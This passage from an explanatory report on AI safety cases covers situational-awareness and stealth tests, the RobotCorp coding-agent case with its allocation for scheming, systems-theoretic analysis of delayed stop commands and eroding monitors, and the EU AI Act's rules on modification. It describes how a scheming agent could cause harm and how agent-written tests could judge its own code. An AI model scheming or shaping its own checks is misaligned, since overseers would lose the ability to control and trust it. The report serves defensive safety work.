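A model may do badly on a test of situational awareness because it lacks facts about its deployment, and then receive those facts through prompts, memory or tool results. Scaffolding can also join many harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence, so the model may need less stealth than the tests require. The reviewers reached these conclusions by reasoning and did not run an experiment. They judged that the tests gave moderate evidence that the model could not do the tasks tested, but only weak evidence of its inability in deployment.

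They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth at all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. Nobody hid anything, but the update was authorised to change millions of machines at once. Their Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss fell below their own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. In 2012, the company's faulty trading software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million.

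The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. The company may have a detailed system model that it has not published.

### RobotCorp's boundary

Some of the same people then tried to write a case with a clear boundary. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for the robots.

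| Inside the assured boundary | Outside it, although the case relies on it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 as RobotCorp has set it up, with its scaffolding and permissions | The base Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied |
| Checks on the code that the agent writes | The internet and the wider network |
| Changes to the robots that limit harm from bad code | RobotCorp's corporate functions |
| Monitoring for attacks on the company's other systems | Laws, regulators and the person who makes the decision |

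The main claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm from three months of using the agent is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that the agent helps to create. The case divides this probability among three causes:

1/20,000 (malicious people) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000

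The draft leaves malicious people and mistakes to separate safety cases. It divides scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through RobotCorp's other systems, but allocates the full 1 in 40,000 to the first, which leaves nothing for the second. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet set the allocations at this level, so the total is a target, not an estimate.

The claim about code checks applies to a particular combination of model version, scaffolding and permissions. If any of the three changes, the agent can propose code but not merge it into the product until the new combination passes the tests. This lets RobotCorp keep using the agent while the evidence is out of date.

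The agent may also write some of the tests, comments and descriptions that people later use to judge whether its code is safe. RobotCorp therefore gives this material no weight until somebody confirms it independently.

RobotCorp's team had first hoped to use Google DeepMind's case as a ready-made argument about a component, but it fit poorly because it assumed oversight within Google and dealt only with far larger harms. Barrett and colleagues note that a customer gets the model without the developer's oversight. They recommend that developers publish the conditions under which their safety claims apply and the ways the model might fail, much as car-part suppliers do under an assume-guarantee contract.

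The example shows how to set out a case but doesn't show that such an agent would be safe. Most of the evidence for the code checks is still marked "to be gathered", so the team changed the decision the case was meant to support. RobotCorp's chief executive would decide whether to pay for more work on the controls, rather than whether to deploy the agent.

### Mapping control and feedback

A boundary diagram shows which parts belong to the system, but an engineer also needs to know whether anyone can intervene in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic frontier AI developer, reconstructed from public documents, that uses a coding agent internally.

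One of the methods starts with the losses the organisation wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. The analysts then draw every controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. In their main diagram, a safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both change the company's code. The analysts ask how each action could lead to harm, for example by happening too late, and what might cause that.

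The safety team can stop the agent, for instance, but a stop command does no good if it comes after the agent has done the damage. The command might come late because approval is slow or because a warning is waiting in a queue. No part has failed in either case, so testing each part separately would not reveal the problem.

The same method would improve the claim about the video encoder. Suppose the service publishes 1,000 clips a minute, a complaint takes two hours to reach an engineer, and switching back to the old encoder takes ten more minutes. A fault that the automatic check misses could affect 130,000 clips. The service can reduce that number without changing the network, by sending complaints to the engineer faster or releasing new versions to a few viewers first.

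Carlucci and colleagues also looked for problems that could develop gradually. A company may grant exceptions to its permissions, remove alerts that seem useless and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. A new model can cause a sudden mismatch if the monitors are still calibrated for the old one. Code written by the agent can also become the standard by which people and programs judge its later code.

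A list of changes that void a claim should therefore include gradual changes that exceed a limit. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measures auditors could track, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. A developer could agree in advance that the claim lapses when any of these passes a set value.

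Somebody must also have the power to act when a claim lapses. In the published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority for expanding a deployment but none for restricting it. The companies may have given someone this power without publishing it. The other findings are also possibilities drawn from public documents, and the researchers did not have the internal data to confirm them.

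### Purpose and modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has its own rules for when a new use or a change requires a new assessment. It sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission explains that a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU product laws cover, or because the Act lists its use as high-risk.

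The second route depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose an interpretation of these rules, though the final version may differ. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by stating that it excludes high-risk uses. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that human involvement doesn't change the category either, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

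Suppose a company sells a route planner for delivery vans that learns travel times from data and counts as an AI system under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services but not planning deliveries. If an ambulance service starts using the planner to decide which crew to send, that may change the planner's intended purpose and make it high-risk, unless an exemption applies. The ambulance service would then take on the provider's duties, even if it had not changed the code.

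The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, and whoever makes the modification can become the provider. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A developer could similarly list in a scope claim the changes it has already tested.

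The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A survival model built only to study old records could qualify, but a hospital could not rely on that exemption if it used the model to choose treatments.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

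The legal test for a change also differs from the test for a scope claim. When the hypothetical video service switches its score to watch time, viewers' behaviour enters the optimisation scope. But the encoder's purpose is still to compress videos, which is not a listed high-risk use, so the change would probably not trigger the high-risk rules, although other rules might apply. A company that reviewed its claims only when the Act required a new assessment would miss this change.

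### Where to draw the boundary

A critic might say that a deployed system has no natural boundary. An encoder affects viewers, who affect advertisers, who affect what people make videos about. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different boundaries and find different hazards. A company could also choose a boundary that leaves out whatever is inconvenient. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a safety case makes sense only because its authors defined the system narrowly.

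But a boundary can be useful without being natural, as long as it suits a particular decision and a particular kind of harm. The people making the claim can go through each thing that could affect whether the harm happens and put the ones they control inside the boundary. They should list the rest as assumptions and say how they will notice if one stops being true. The claim has to mention anything that feeds data into training, or into a choice between versions, whether or not they control it. For the video service, the boundary can leave out the power grid, but it has to include viewing records as soon as they affect the score.

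Moving the boundary can also make a system safer. RobotCorp's team could not make a convincing case for the coding agent alone. When they included the code-checking process and the robots, they could add safeguards to both, such as physical limits that a robot's software cannot override.

The critic is still right about effects that no single organisation controls. If every video service optimises for watch time, people may sleep less even if each service has only a small effect. Prices may change in the same way when several sellers use learning programs. No single service or seller can make a scope claim that covers the whole market, so regulators or independent researchers would have to study the combined effect.

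### What the extra work costs

Scope claims are attractive because they are short. "It can only name a move" is easier to check than nine sentences about software, staff and data. One round of review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and the project that produced the RobotCorp example lasted 12 weeks and did not gather most of the evidence. Few people would do that much work for every new use of every model.

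The longer claim, however, keeps much of the shorter one's simplicity because it still doesn't require anyone to predict the optimiser's strategies. The check on finished clips applies whatever sequence of QPs the network chooses. The extra work is following the outputs to the people and machines that use them. The developer can limit that work by stating which uses the claim covers and leaving anyone with a different use to make a new claim.

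The amount of detail should also depend on what the system can affect. For a chess program on a phone with no network access, all nine parts might fit into a short paragraph. A claim about a coding agent that can change a robot's software needs far more detail, because a short claim about the model's text output would leave out most of the danger.

Developers can often simplify a claim by narrowing the system. Suppose the video service lets its agent choose only one of two approved scores and one of three target bitrates. The service can then train and test the encoder on all six combinations before the agent starts work. If the agent can write any score, the service can't test every combination in advance.
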